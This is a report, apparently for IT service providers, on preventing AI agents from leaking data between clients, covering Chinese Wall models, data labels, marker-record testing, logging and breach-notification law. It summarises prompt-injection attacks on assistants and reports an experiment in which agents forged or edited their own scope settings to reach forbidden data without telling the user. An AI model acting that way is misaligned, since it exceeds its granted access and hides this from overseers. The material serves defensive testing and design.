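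Detailed instructions can fail just as badly. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that takes a personal assistant through fixed steps to check identity and obtain consent before it shares anything. The assistant leaked 1.9 to 3.0% of protected items under attacks the prompt's designers had found, but 43.8 to 75.6% under three new ones. The new attacks contained no injected commands. One presented the request as ordinary shared work, so the model didn't recognize that the steps applied.

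*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tested separate sessions on the access tasks from Muses-Bench, the benchmark described earlier. Each user got an isolated worker, and ordinary code then checked the worker's reply for protected strings. With a DeepSeek model, the share of authorized users who got what they asked for rose from 59.7% to 98.9%, and the privacy score rose from 92.6% to 100%.

The perfect privacy score is weak evidence of privacy, because the check and the score both look for the same listed strings. A worker that paraphrased a secret would pass both. Before the check, the DeepSeek workers scored 93.2%, about the same as the shared agent, which suggests the workers could still see protected data. Isolation seems to have made the agent more useful, while the check removed the leaks. A provider that starts a fresh session for the law firm also has to keep the practice's data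 out of everything that session can open.

Separate stores and labeled entries should return the same notes when the code is correct. But if a programmer's mistake makes a search skip the label filter, it covers all 40 clients, while a search of one client's store can return only the notes in that store. Labels make sharing easier, since an engineer can release a note by changing its label. For 40 clients, separate stores plus a small common store of reviewed procedures seem the safer choice.

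### The Chinese wall

Consultants faced this problem long before agents did. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) mathematically modeled a rule for financial analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst may choose any client at first, but after seeing one bank's plans, they may not see another bank's. British stock exchange rules of this kind had the force of law.

In the model, a subject is a user or a program that acts for one, and an object is a file about one company. Let y(o) be the company that object o concerns, and x(o) its conflict class, which is the group of competitors to which that company belongs. A subject may read object o if, for every object p it has already accessed,

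x(p) ≠ x(o) or y(p) = y(o).

A subject may write to o if the read rule allows access to it and the subject can read no object p for which

y(p) ≠ y(o) and y(p) ≠ y₀.

Here y₀ stands for sanitized information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Every subject may read it.

Suppose a provider's agent serves three competing banks, A, B and C, and two competing oil companies, D and E. Under the rule, a new session may read any of the five clients' files. If it reads A's files, it can no longer read B's or C's, but it can still read either oil company's. Once it also reads D's files, it can no longer read E's.

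Brewer and Nash prove that the smallest number of subjects that can read everything between them equals the size of the largest conflict class, which here is three. One session can read A and D, another B and E, and another C. Two sessions can't cover the three banks, because each can read only one. But if all three sessions read D, none can read E, and the provider needs a fourth.

This result covers only reading. The session that has read A and D can't write to either company's files. Without that restriction, it could copy A's plans into D's files. A session that had already read B's files and then read D's would then have information about two competing banks.

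*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) points out that a subject that has read two companies' files can't write anything. To do ordinary work for all five companies, the provider therefore needs five sessions, each confined to one company. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) also finds the write rule very restrictive and proposes letting the set of conflicts change as information moves, so that walls are added only where they are needed.

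Sandhu instead keeps the restriction but applies it to programs rather than people. An employee who works on two projects logs in separately for each, and every program started in one login can reach only that project. Sandhu argues that a firm has to trust its people anyway, because no software can stop a consultant from leaking information over the phone. Separate logins are very close to giving an agent a new session and a new token for every ticket.

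Brewer and Nash warned against counting one user's programs as separate subjects, because the user could then read two competing banks' data by using two programs. The warning applies to agents that share a memory. If the session for bank B can search notes written by the session for bank A, the two sessions are effectively one subject, even if the broker issues them separate tokens.

*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter, says the original proof has a major flaw. The numbers for five companies are small enough to check by hand, so they don't depend on that proof.

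Conflict classes suit a provider poorly. The dental practice and the law firm don't compete, so the original rule would let one session read both clients' records, even though neither has agreed to let the other see them. The provider can fix this by treating all 40 clients as one conflict class. It then needs at least 40 sessions, each able to read and write for exactly one client.

### Labels that travel with the data

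Sandhu also expressed the wall as labels on files. A permitted label names at most one bank and at most one oil company, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 permitted labels for the five companies, counting "none" as an option in each group. Anything that mixes data from two banks gets a special label that no session may hold.

Information-flow control extends this idea. Each piece of data carries a label that determines who may receive it, the software copies the label to everything derived from that data, and code checks the label before anything leaves. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a set of permitted readers as the label. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

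{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The practice's records would carry the label {practice, provider}, and the law firm's would carry {law firm, provider}. Anything made from both sets of records would carry {provider}, so the agent could show it to the engineer but couldn't send it to either client.

A model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so the only safe assumption is that each output inherits every restriction on the data there. Under that assumption, an agent that has read a ticket from each of two clients can no longer reply to either, because its reply might contain the other client's data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion. *AgentKernel* (2026) avoids part of it by labeling each memory entry instead of the whole session, and keeps entries private unless someone shares them. Starting a fresh session for each client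 is a simpler way to avoid the problem, because all the client data in the session has the same label.

Another approach has one model plan the work without seeing the text, while a second model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the reading model keep its tools but uses labels to restrict its calls. This design and an older one, CaMeL, resisted all 105 attacks in a test even with the policies switched off, so the test can't show how much protection the policies add.

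Separation reduces the number of tasks agents complete, by amounts that vary greatly. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes its whole plan before any tool runs, and code then checks the labels at each step. Results go into memory with their labels, and a summary keeps the restrictions of its source. Later plans can refer to a stored result by its description, but the planning model never sees its contents. Attacks succeeded in none of the single-request tests and 0.2% of those with linked requests. Label checking cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% on linked ones.

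Girrens and Wang attribute most of that loss to labels for trustworthiness, which stop the agent from acting on outside information. Many legitimate jobs, such as paying an invoice, require the agent to act on such information. A provider that uses labels only to decide which client may receive which data might lose less.

FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' defense, interfered much less with harmless tasks. It labels records by where they came from and intercepts every attempt to write or share. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defense. A model still judges whether an output reveals a protected record, but it receives only the record and the output, so an attacker can't influence it through the conversation. Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal for one person's assistant and left prompt injection to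 other defenses.

Labels can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked a person before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. An agent with label checks, which asked only when an action broke a rule, completed just as many tasks with about 32 approvals. PRUDENTIA, their agent that also tells the model about the labels so it can plan around them, completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent without labels. The model dates from 2025, so current completion rates are probably higher, but fewer requests would still help an engineer who approves them all day.

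### One question for 40 clients

Some tasks concern every client, such as finding out which of the 40 are exposed to a flaw that a vendor has just announced in its remote-access software. One session with 40 tokens could find out, but it would collect all 40 clients' records in one context window. The provider can instead split the task:

1. The engineer writes the question from the vendor's notice, before anyone looks at client data.
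2. Ordinary code starts one session for each client, with a read-only token for that client, an empty context and no access to other clients' memory.
3. Each session fills in a form with two fields. The status is "affected", "not affected" or "unknown", and the version comes from a list of those the vendor has released.
4. The code marks any answer that doesn't fit the form as "unknown". It adds the client's name itself, so no model writes one.
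5. The code puts the 40 answers in a table for the engineer.
6. For each affected client, the code starts a new session to install the update.

If the provider's inventory records versions reliably, a database query can answer the question without a model. The agents are useful where the evidence is messier, for example when the version appears only in an old ticket or on a device's settings page.

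Having code combine the answers matters because a coordinating model that read free text from 40 sessions would recreate the shared context that the provider was trying to avoid. Gupta and colleagues also tested teams whose agents communicated only through a coordinating agent. Averaged over eight models, these teams passed on 26.4% of inappropriate facts, compared with 36.8% for a single agent and 19.0% for teams without a coordinator. With Kimi K2.5, the coordinated team passed on more than the single agent did, 57.9% compared with 49.5%.

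The form also limits how much any session can reveal. With three statuses and, say, 20 versions, there are 60 possible answers, which carry at most log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits of information (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). A 200-character text field that allows 95 different characters can carry up to 200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits, over 200 times as much.

If planted text hijacks the session for one client, it can falsify that client's row but can't read or change the other 39. A false "not affected" is still dangerous because the client stays exposed and nobody checks again. The provider can compare the answers with its inventory and recheck any that don't match. If 5% of the 40 sessions fail to return a usable form, an engineer also has to check about two clients by hand.

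The form's main disadvantage is that it captures only what somebody thought to ask. A shared session might reveal that the same unfamiliar address had signed in at three clients, which would suggest a single intruder. The provider can add a field for sign-in addresses and use code to find matches, but only if someone expects to need it. This limitation matters in security work, where the important clue is often unexpected.

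### What can still leak

Engineers will want a comments field, because "unknown" alone doesn't explain what went wrong. That field can carry names, passwords or injected instructions into whatever reads the table next. It is safer to keep the comment in the client's own store and put only a link in the table for engineers to follow.

Telling clients how many of them are affected can reveal which ones are. If a provider tells its two law firms that one of them is affected, the unaffected firm knows it is the other. More generally, a client that knows its own status can work out how many of the others are affected, and if the answer is none or all of them, it knows every other client's status. A count of three out of 40 reveals much less, but if the count rises to four in the week a new client joins, that suggests the new client is affected. The provider can avoid this by telling each client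 only its own result.

Shim and colleagues show that an agent can also disclose information through what it leaves out. For example, if the provider publishes a list of clients it has confirmed as safe, readers will draw conclusions about the clients that are not on it.

The question itself is a template sent to all 40 sessions and perhaps stored in each client's logs. If the engineer writes it after investigating the dental practice, it may mention the practice's unusual X-ray add-on. The template can also leak information if it changes partway through. If an answer from the practice causes the code to ask the law firm an extra question, the law firm's logs will reveal something about that answer. SPA handles such cases by applying the restrictions on confidential data to every step that runs because of that data. At a provider, the simplest solution is to settle the questions before the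 first session starts and ask follow-up questions only in the session of the client whose answer prompted them.

### Reusing a lesson without the client

Keeping all 40 clients apart would also stop the provider from using what it learns at one client to help another. Brewer and Nash allow such sharing through sanitized information, which any subject may read. But their write rule bars a subject from writing to one dataset if it can read unsanitized information in a different one. An agent session that has read the practice's files therefore can't write to the sanitized store, so it can't itself share what it learned there. Sandhu notes that under this rule even a consultant with only one client can't publish anything.

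An engineer can do it instead. Automatic cleaning is a poor substitute because, as the backup example showed, it can remove a client's explanation and leave the client's exception in the code. Labels also require a person, since a lesson derived from the practice's ticket keeps the practice's label until someone with authority removes it. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no general way to request that removal, because whether private information may be released depends heavily on the situation.

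The engineer also has to decide how to word the lesson for other clients. A useful shared version would be: "List every folder the backup leaves out, and confirm that this client has another copy of each." The veterinary clinic's agent would have failed this check, and the wording includes nothing about the practice. Copying the practice's backup script would spread its exception to other clients, while deleting the line that skips the imaging folder would lose the lesson.

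Gupta and colleagues found some support for preparing information this way. Violations fell substantially when they gave a single agent each useful fact with its private details removed, along with a note on what was private. They call this condition idealized because someone must know in advance what is appropriate to share, a judgment a reviewing engineer would make.

Removing names doesn't always hide which client a lesson came from. Brewer and Nash caution that sanitizing works only when there is enough data to prevent readers from inferring the source. A provider could hold a lesson back until the same fault has appeared at several clients, but until then it would have to solve the fault from scratch each time. It should also keep a private record of where each lesson came from, so that if one turns out to be wrong, an engineer can find and withdraw every procedure based on it.

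## Testing for contamination between clients

A provider that has separated its clients' credentials, records and memory still has to test whether the separation works. It can't rely on the agent to report a failure, so the evidence has to come from the servers the agent used. In the hotel experiment described earlier, twelve agents got around the restriction by supplying their own scope setting, and Baig and colleagues found that none mentioned it in its answer to the user.

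The tests below need test tenants, which the provider fills with invented staff, tickets and files. The agent, its tools, the memory store and the credential broker should be the same versions that serve real clients, because any of them could cause a leak.

### Planting marker records

A marker is a harmless invented record that exists in only one place, so finding it anywhere else reveals a leak. The provider puts different markers in each test tenant and has the agent work through ordinary tickets for every tenant. It then checks whether anything the agent produced for one tenant contains another tenant's markers. If each mailbox, file and memory note has its own marker, a match also shows where the leaked text came from.

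Markers only work if the agent has a reason to repeat them. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested two tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that put a marker word before an application's hidden instructions and raise an alarm if the word appears in the output. With default settings, neither tool detected any leaks of those instructions. Rebuff puts the word inside a comment, which a model is likely to ignore. A provider should instead use something the agent needs for its work, such as a device name or a ticket reference.

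Markers should also look ordinary. El Yagoubi and colleagues found few word-for-word leaks of obvious markers, which they attribute to models having learned not to output such strings. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) used both odd markers, which were network addresses from ranges reserved for documentation, and realistic ones, which looked like a company's own addresses and computer names. An agent that acts on a documentation address can't disturb a real machine, but realistic markers better test how the agent treats ordinary data.

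The search has to cover final outputs, messages between agents, text sent to tools, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 4,979 tests on models from 2024. In 41.7% of them, private data leaked into messages or memory but not into the final output. The provider should keep its list of markers where no agent can read it, and exclude the search's own log from later searches, or every marker will turn up there.

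A clean result may only mean that the search is broken, so the provider should copy one marker into the wrong tenant on purpose and confirm that the search finds it. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned. They also confirmed that their server returned the right rows to an entitled user, since a server that returned nothing to anyone would pass every leak test.

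### Leaks in different words

Searching for exact text misses leaks that have been paraphrased. If the practice's notes say that a named receptionist will be dismissed on Friday, the agent might write to the law firm that "another client is about to lose its front desk". In a test on 1,000 pieces of text, El Yagoubi and colleagues found only 8% of leaks by searching for exact markers, partly because only some of the private data consisted of markers. This search raised no false alarms. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers increased the share of leaks found to 18%. A small language model used as a judge found 92.6%, but it also flagged about 5 or 6% of clean text.

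A provider can make paraphrased leaks easier to detect by planting facts as well as strings. *ContextLeak* (2025) used random characters, strings of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." A provider might plant a statement that the test practice closes every third Wednesday to have its kiln inspected. Most rewordings would still contain "kiln", and a judge could check for the rest of the statement.

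Several unusual facts together are stronger evidence than one. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Who Owns This Agent?* to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it. Their markers can be combinations of properties, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, that the agent needs for its task and so can't remove by rewording. The investigator picks a secret set of markers and counts a match only if enough of them appear. If three planted facts each had a 1% chance of appearing in a law firm session by coincidence, and those coincidences were independent, all three would appear in about one in a million sessions.

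A provider that trains a model on clients' tickets needs another test, because searching logs and memory won't show what the model has memorized. The study of marker addresses planted 20 markers, with ten copies of each, among 3,000 ordinary records. After training, it compared each marker with 100 variants of the same form and ranked them by how well the model predicted them. The score was

log₂ 101 − log₂ rank.

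If the model predicts a marker better than every variant, the marker has rank 1 and scores about 6.7 bits. Markers the model has never seen score about 1 bit on average.

### Running the same task with and without another client's work

No marker would have caught the dental practice's backup exception, because the script it left at the veterinary clinic contained nothing that identified the practice. To find such silent rule changes, the provider has to compare what the agent does with and without the earlier work:

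1. An engineer picks a rule that is right for client A and wrong for client B, and writes down the correct result for B.
2. The agent does B's task several times, starting each time from the same clean memory.
3. The agent does A's work and then B's task, the same number of times. The provider restores the clean memory before each repeat.
4. The agent does B's task after work for A that involves no special rule, again with the same number of repeats.
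5. Code compares the answers, tool calls and stored scripts.

Step 4 includes neutral work because any extra text in the context window can change what an agent does. If B's results go wrong only after the work with the special rule, the rule is the likely cause.

A test for contamination needs to compare the agent's tool calls as well as its answers. In one of the Slack tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, the agent told a user that #general was for official announcements and that meeting notes belonged in #random. A later user asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, but the agent posted it in #random. A reply saying "I've posted your survey" would be the same for either channel, but the tool calls would differ.

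Tests need to be repeated because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 setups ten times each on 500 coding tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text, because the computers running the model don't perform every calculation identically. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then took different approaches. All three models tested were open-weight, so a provider should measure how much its own agent varies.

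Suppose the agent leaves a folder out of the backup in one run out of five even with a clean memory. A single run with the practice's work and a single run without it will then differ by chance 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Ten runs of each are much more informative. If the folder is missing in seven of the ten runs after the practice's work and in none of the others, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 0.3% of the time.

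Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the practice's work raises the error rate from 5% to 50%, about 15 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a rise from 5% to 20%, the same chance requires about 75 runs of each kind.

The provider can also run many tasks twice, once with the earlier work and once without it, and compare each task's two outcomes, as So and colleagues did with their memory notes. Only tasks whose outcome changes count. If nine tasks go wrong only with the earlier work and none go wrong only without it, the probability of a split that uneven in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

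This method finds only the rules somebody thought to test. Yang, Li and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and a provider could start from its documented exceptions for each client. The comparison also misses a bad rule that was already in the "clean" memory, since it affects every run equally. If the backup exception has already become the provider's normal practice, for example, every run will give the same wrong result, so the engineer writes down the correct result first.

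### Checking accounts that should not have changed

After each test task, the provider can compare every other test tenant with a copy saved beforehand. So and colleagues did this row by row for the account whose credential they had exposed. They compared only records that the account's owner can write, such as orders and sent emails, and ignored received emails, which other people's actions can change. A provider would compare user accounts, administrative roles, sign-in rules, mail forwarding and backup settings.

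People and automatic updates change live tenants all day, so the provider needs to match each change to an open ticket for the same client. That check would have caught the mix-up at Northgate Dental Laboratory, which had not requested the change.

A comparison of saved states misses anything the agent only read, as well as changes it reversed before the second copy. An agent could open the law firm's mailbox and copy a password without creating any difference between the two copies. The comparison also often misses errors in changes the client requested. The veterinary clinic had asked for a backup, so a new backup script in its tenant would look correct even if its contents were wrong. The provider needs server logs to find reads and reversed changes, and paired runs to find the bad script.

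### What the logs must record

The table shows what the provider would need to have recorded to detect the Northgate mistake.

| Record | Where it comes from | Value in the Northgate case |
|---|---|---|
| Client the task is for | Ticketing system | Northgate Dental |
| Client actually touched | Service that carried out the request | Northgate Dental Laboratory |
| Token used, and the clients it allowed | Credential broker and service | A valid token for the laboratory |
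| Session that received the token | Credential broker | The session working on the ticket |
| Session that presented the token | Gateway in front of the service | The same session |
| Data sources read | Databases, search indexes and memory store | Client directory and the laboratory's user list |

The engineer was authorized to work in both tenants, so only the mismatch between the first two rows reveals the mistake. An ordinary access log would show an engineer disabling an account, which is routine. If someone has filed the ticket under the wrong client, even those two rows will match, and the mistake won't show.

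The log has to record which clients a token allowed at the time of each request, because the token's name or location may not show that its permissions have changed. Baig and colleagues studied twelve agents that had forged their scope. They first checked whether each agent had used a different settings file from the one it received, but this found only five, because the other seven had edited their own file. Comparing the permissions in force at each request found all twelve.

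The list of data sources must include joined tables and the identifiers of memory notes. In an earlier version of the hotel system, programmers wrote joins as free text, and the log named only the main table. A join to guest records could therefore be unfiltered and missing from the log.

Logs that identify callers only by their credentials can attribute requests to the wrong caller. In the hotel experiment, each trial had its own session file, but all the files were in one folder, and some agents used a neighboring trial's file. The server recorded each request under the trial named in the file, so a Claude trial that had leaked nothing appeared to have followed an injected instruction. Baig and colleagues found the error from the timestamps, since each trial's real requests fell within a few minutes of each other.

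At a provider, a session working for the law firm might obtain the token issued for the dental practice's session. If it used that token to read the practice's records, the log would show the practice's session reading the practice's own data. An investigator would see nothing wrong, or would blame the engineer on the practice's ticket. The last two session records in the table prevent this mistake if the gateway identifies the calling session independently of the token, for example by the machine or connection it uses.

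Logs should also include refused requests, which may be the first sign of a hijacked agent. They won't include requests that a tool gives the agent no way to make. When the hotel tool had no parameter for naming a hotel, an agent couldn't make a well-formed request through MCP for another hotel's data. An agent might have tried if the tool had allowed it, even though the log showed no attempts.

Detailed logs bring many clients' data back together. To avoid this, the provider can keep full tool results in each client's own store and put only record identifiers in a central log that working agents can't search.

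### How many clean runs are enough

If each run has a probability p of leaking and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05. For small p, this gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Bounding the leak rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a leak. If 40 clients each send five tickets a day, that rate could still mean a leak every five days on average. One leak in the 3,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, and getting it back to 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs in total with no second leak.

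These figures hold only if the test detects every leak. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With the judge, which detects 92.6% of leaks, 3,000 clean runs still give a bound of about 0.11%. With an exact search that detects 8%, the bound rises to 1.25%.

Repeating a few tasks many times also weakens the result. Suppose the provider runs 100 tasks 30 times each. If each task either always leaks or never does, the 3,000 runs give no more information than 100 runs would, and the bound is 3%.

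The order of the clients matters too, since work for A may affect B even if work for B doesn't affect A. With 40 clients there are 1,560 ordered pairs, so testing each pair 3,000 times would take 4.68 million runs. The provider could instead draw a pair at random for each of 3,000 runs, but this can miss a serious fault. If one pair leaks every time and the others never do, the average leak rate is 1/1,560, or 0.064%, and there is about a 15% chance that the sample never includes that pair.

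Testing every pair twice is better. It takes 3,120 runs, and if all are clean, it puts the average leak rate across pairs below about 0.1%. It will catch any pair that always leaks, provided the detector works, but it has an 81% chance of missing a pair that leaks in one run out of ten. The provider should therefore add runs for the pairs it most expects to leak, such as clients with similar names, the same specialist software or a shared bookkeeper, and report those runs separately so that they don't distort the average.

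Marker searches need less planning because testers can check one session for the law firm for the markers of all 39 other clients. But a single faulty search during the session could expose several clients at once, so the session counts as one run, not 39.

A clean result applies only to the system the provider tested, and a new model may behave differently with the same tools and instructions, as the hotel experiment showed.

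After a model update, the provider should repeat every test whose result depends on the model's choices. It should repeat tests of the database filter when the code or database changes. A first batch of 300 runs without contamination puts an upper bound of 1% on the contamination rate. That is a reasonable minimum before the new model handles real tickets. The full set can follow while engineers approve the changes the new model proposes.

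### Monitoring live work

Code can compare the client on the ticket with the client in every request, and it can block requests that don't match instead of just reporting them. This check takes few resources and requires no judgment. Jobs that legitimately cover several clients would set off false alarms unless the provider lists every client in the task.

Looking for paraphrased leaks in live work is harder because real leaks should be rare. Suppose a judge reads one piece of text from each of 200 sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 leaks. At 4.8%, the lower of El Yagoubi and colleagues' false alarm rates, the judge would raise about 9.6 false alarms a day and catch a real leak about every five days. Only about one alarm in 50 would be real, so engineers would probably stop reading the alarms.

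A judge that is stricter about what counts as a leak raises fewer false alarms but misses more leaks. On a set of 200 pieces of text, El Yagoubi and colleagues' loosest setting missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of clean text, while the strictest missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%. Simple pattern matching can also raise false alarms, because a ticket number such as TIC-987-65-4321 looks like it contains an American social security number.

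Gupta and colleagues used two judges and required both to agree when checking an agent's summary of facts, where private and useful details are hard to separate. For messages between agents, they accepted a finding from either judge. The pair agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.7% of decisions. That is accurate enough to choose which sessions a person should review, but not for a provider to delete records or accuse anyone based only on the judges' findings.

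Given these error rates, it makes sense to run the exact checks on everything and use judges on a sample of sessions, plus any session another check flagged. With a client's permission, the provider can also leave a few markers in that client's live tenant, since a marker that turns up elsewhere can be interpreted without a judge.

### What to do after a hit

Deleting the leaked text immediately is tempting, but it can destroy the evidence of where else the text went. A safer order is:

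1. Pause the session and every other session that can read the same memory or files. If the marker was in a shared store, this may mean stopping work for all 40 clients.
2. Revoke the session's tokens and any tokens derived from them, using the broker's records to find them all.
3. Save protected copies of the logs and memory.
4. Trace which sessions read the source, what they wrote and which clients received it.
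5. Remove the source and everything derived from it, including summaries, scripts, cached results and search index entries.
6. Correct the affected clients' systems and repeat the test that found the problem.

Timestamps make the tracing manageable. Chocron and colleagues have the investigator note when an agent read a marker, so the company hosting the model only has to search a short period of its logs. Similarly, a provider that finds a marker in the law firm's ticket can start with the sessions that wrote to the ticket just before the marker appeared, then work back through the notes and files those sessions read.

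Suppose a paired run shows that the practice's backup note caused the clinic's script to skip the imaging folder. The log of memory notes might show that sessions for three other clients also retrieved the note and that two of them saved scripts based on it. The provider would then need to check the backups of all four clients, remove the two later scripts along with the original, and consider which clients to notify. Since the exception is in the code, the agent could write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code, as Yang, Li and colleagues suggest.

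A few clean runs after a repair don't show that it worked. If the fault appeared in 5% of runs before the repair, ten clean runs in a row would happen about 60% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence takes 59 clean runs in a row.

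## What providers owe clients when an agent crosses between them

When a provider's agent puts one client's data into another client's work, the provider is often the only party that can find out. The client whose data leaked can read its own logs and revoke the access it granted, but neither helps because the leak is in a document the agent wrote for someone else. The affected client has no contract with the organization that received the data, and usually none with the company that supplies the model.

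Carroll (2026), in *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet*, argues that it is unclear who runs, governs and answers for agents, whereas everyone would know whom to complain to about a human worker. That may be true inside a provider, but there is less doubt between provider and client, since the client hired the provider to do the work and the provider chose to use software. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who governs them. In the simplest case, singular governance, one organization controls every agent and can act on the whole system. A provider that runs its own agents is in that position, so it can't easily argue that a failure was beyond its control.

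### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies wherever a client's systems hold information about people, and the UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. The client is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The provider is a processor, which handles the data on the client's behalf under a written contract.

Under Article 28, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. Those instructions cover resetting a login for the dental practice, but they almost certainly don't cover keeping the practice's staff names in a memory that the agent searches while working for the law firm, unless the practice has agreed. A provider that chooses its own purpose for the data becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

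A processor also needs the client's written authorization before it brings in another processor. If the provider sends tickets to a model hosted by another company, that company usually counts as a processor too. Some contracts require the provider to wait for the client to approve each subcontractor by name. Others give general approval, but the provider must still announce a new subcontractor in advance so that the client can object. Microsoft's and AWS's delegation schemes let a provider connect an agent without telling anyone, but the GDPR often doesn't allow this. If the subcontractor fails in its data protection duties, the provider remains fully liable to the client, so it can't refer the client to the model's supplier for compensation.

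The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so an agent's mistake can qualify even without an attacker. Article 33 requires the processor to tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller then has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022*, the 72 hours start when the processor informs the controller, and the processor doesn't need to assess the risk first. A provider should therefore tell its client about a leak even if it looks minor.

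In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the controller's deadline for reporting a breach to authorities from 72 hours to 96, and requiring those reports only for high-risk breaches. The proposal does not address the provider's duty to tell its client.

### NIS2 and accidental leaks

The EU's NIS2 directive regulates managed service providers whether or not personal data is involved. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, so a provider with 40 small clients is probably exempt.

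Larger providers must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including access control and checks on their own suppliers. The directive does not limit each agent session to one client. After a significant incident, the provider must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

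Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 defines a "significant" incident for these providers. A suspected malicious compromise of the service's data counts regardless of how many clients it affects. An accidental compromise counts if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is fewer. With 40 clients of equal size, 5% is two clients, so an accidental leak would have to affect at least three to count. Other criteria could still apply, such as a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower.

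NIS2 also requires providers, "where appropriate", to tell customers about significant incidents likely to harm the service they receive. This wording suits an outage better than a leak, because the practice's login resets and backups still work after its network details have reached the law firm.

### The UK bill in December 2026

The UK's equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The current regulations date from 2018 and implement the EU's first directive, which NIS2 has since replaced in the EU (Heywood, *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). They don't cover managed services as such. Passing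 the bill won't create all the new duties immediately. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, expected the detailed rules on security measures and incident notices to come later, through secondary legislation and after consultation.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as the government first introduced it, exempts small and micro businesses. Providers within its scope would have to send the Information Commission a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72. To decide whether an incident is significant, a provider would weigh several factors, including how many users it affects and whether it compromises the confidentiality of their data, rather than apply a percentage threshold as in the EU.

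An incident could count before anything stops working, because the government's explanatory notes, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), include compromises that have caused no significant disruption yet but might later. Leaked network details fit that description fairly well, although a leak about one dental practice's firewall may not be a significant incident.

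A provider would have to work out which customers the incident is likely to harm and tell them, but only after its full report. This is bad for customers because the full report may take three days. The GDPR's duty to tell the client does not include this delay.

Parliament has also considered measures more relevant to agents and concentrated access. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In February, a committee debated an amendment to cap how many customers one provider may serve, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). A cap would limit the damage from one failure, but separate credentials would also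 do this without forcing any client to change providers.

### Lawyers and consultants

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality covers far more than personal data. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies that duty to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules, and it covers tools that lawyers prompt rather than agents that hold credentials.

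Its reasoning still fits an agent's memory closely. The opinion warns about tools that learn from what lawyers enter, even when only one firm uses them. The tool may later reveal one client's information to a colleague working for another client, and the colleague may pass it on without knowing where it came from. Lawyers therefore need a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool, and a general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A firm that runs one agent with a shared memory across its clients' cases would have a hard time justifying it under this opinion.

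The law firm in the earlier examples is a client of the provider. American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that outside help respects their professional duties, so the firm should ask what the provider's agent can reach. If the agent exposes case files, the firm may have to tell its own clients, because Formal Opinion 483 (2018) requires lawyers to inform current clients of breaches that involve material confidential information.

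Consultants usually have no licensing body comparable to a bar association. Their duties come mostly from contracts and from the general law on confidential information and trade secrets, so a client has to rely more on the contract it negotiated.

### A firewall in the wrong report

Suppose the agent is writing a security report for the law firm, client B. It searches its memory and finds a note about the dental practice, client A. The agent includes in the report the address of the practice's firewall, the outdated software on it and the name of the employee who manages it. A partner at the law firm notices on Monday at 9:00 and emails the provider.

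| Who tells whom | When | Whether the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
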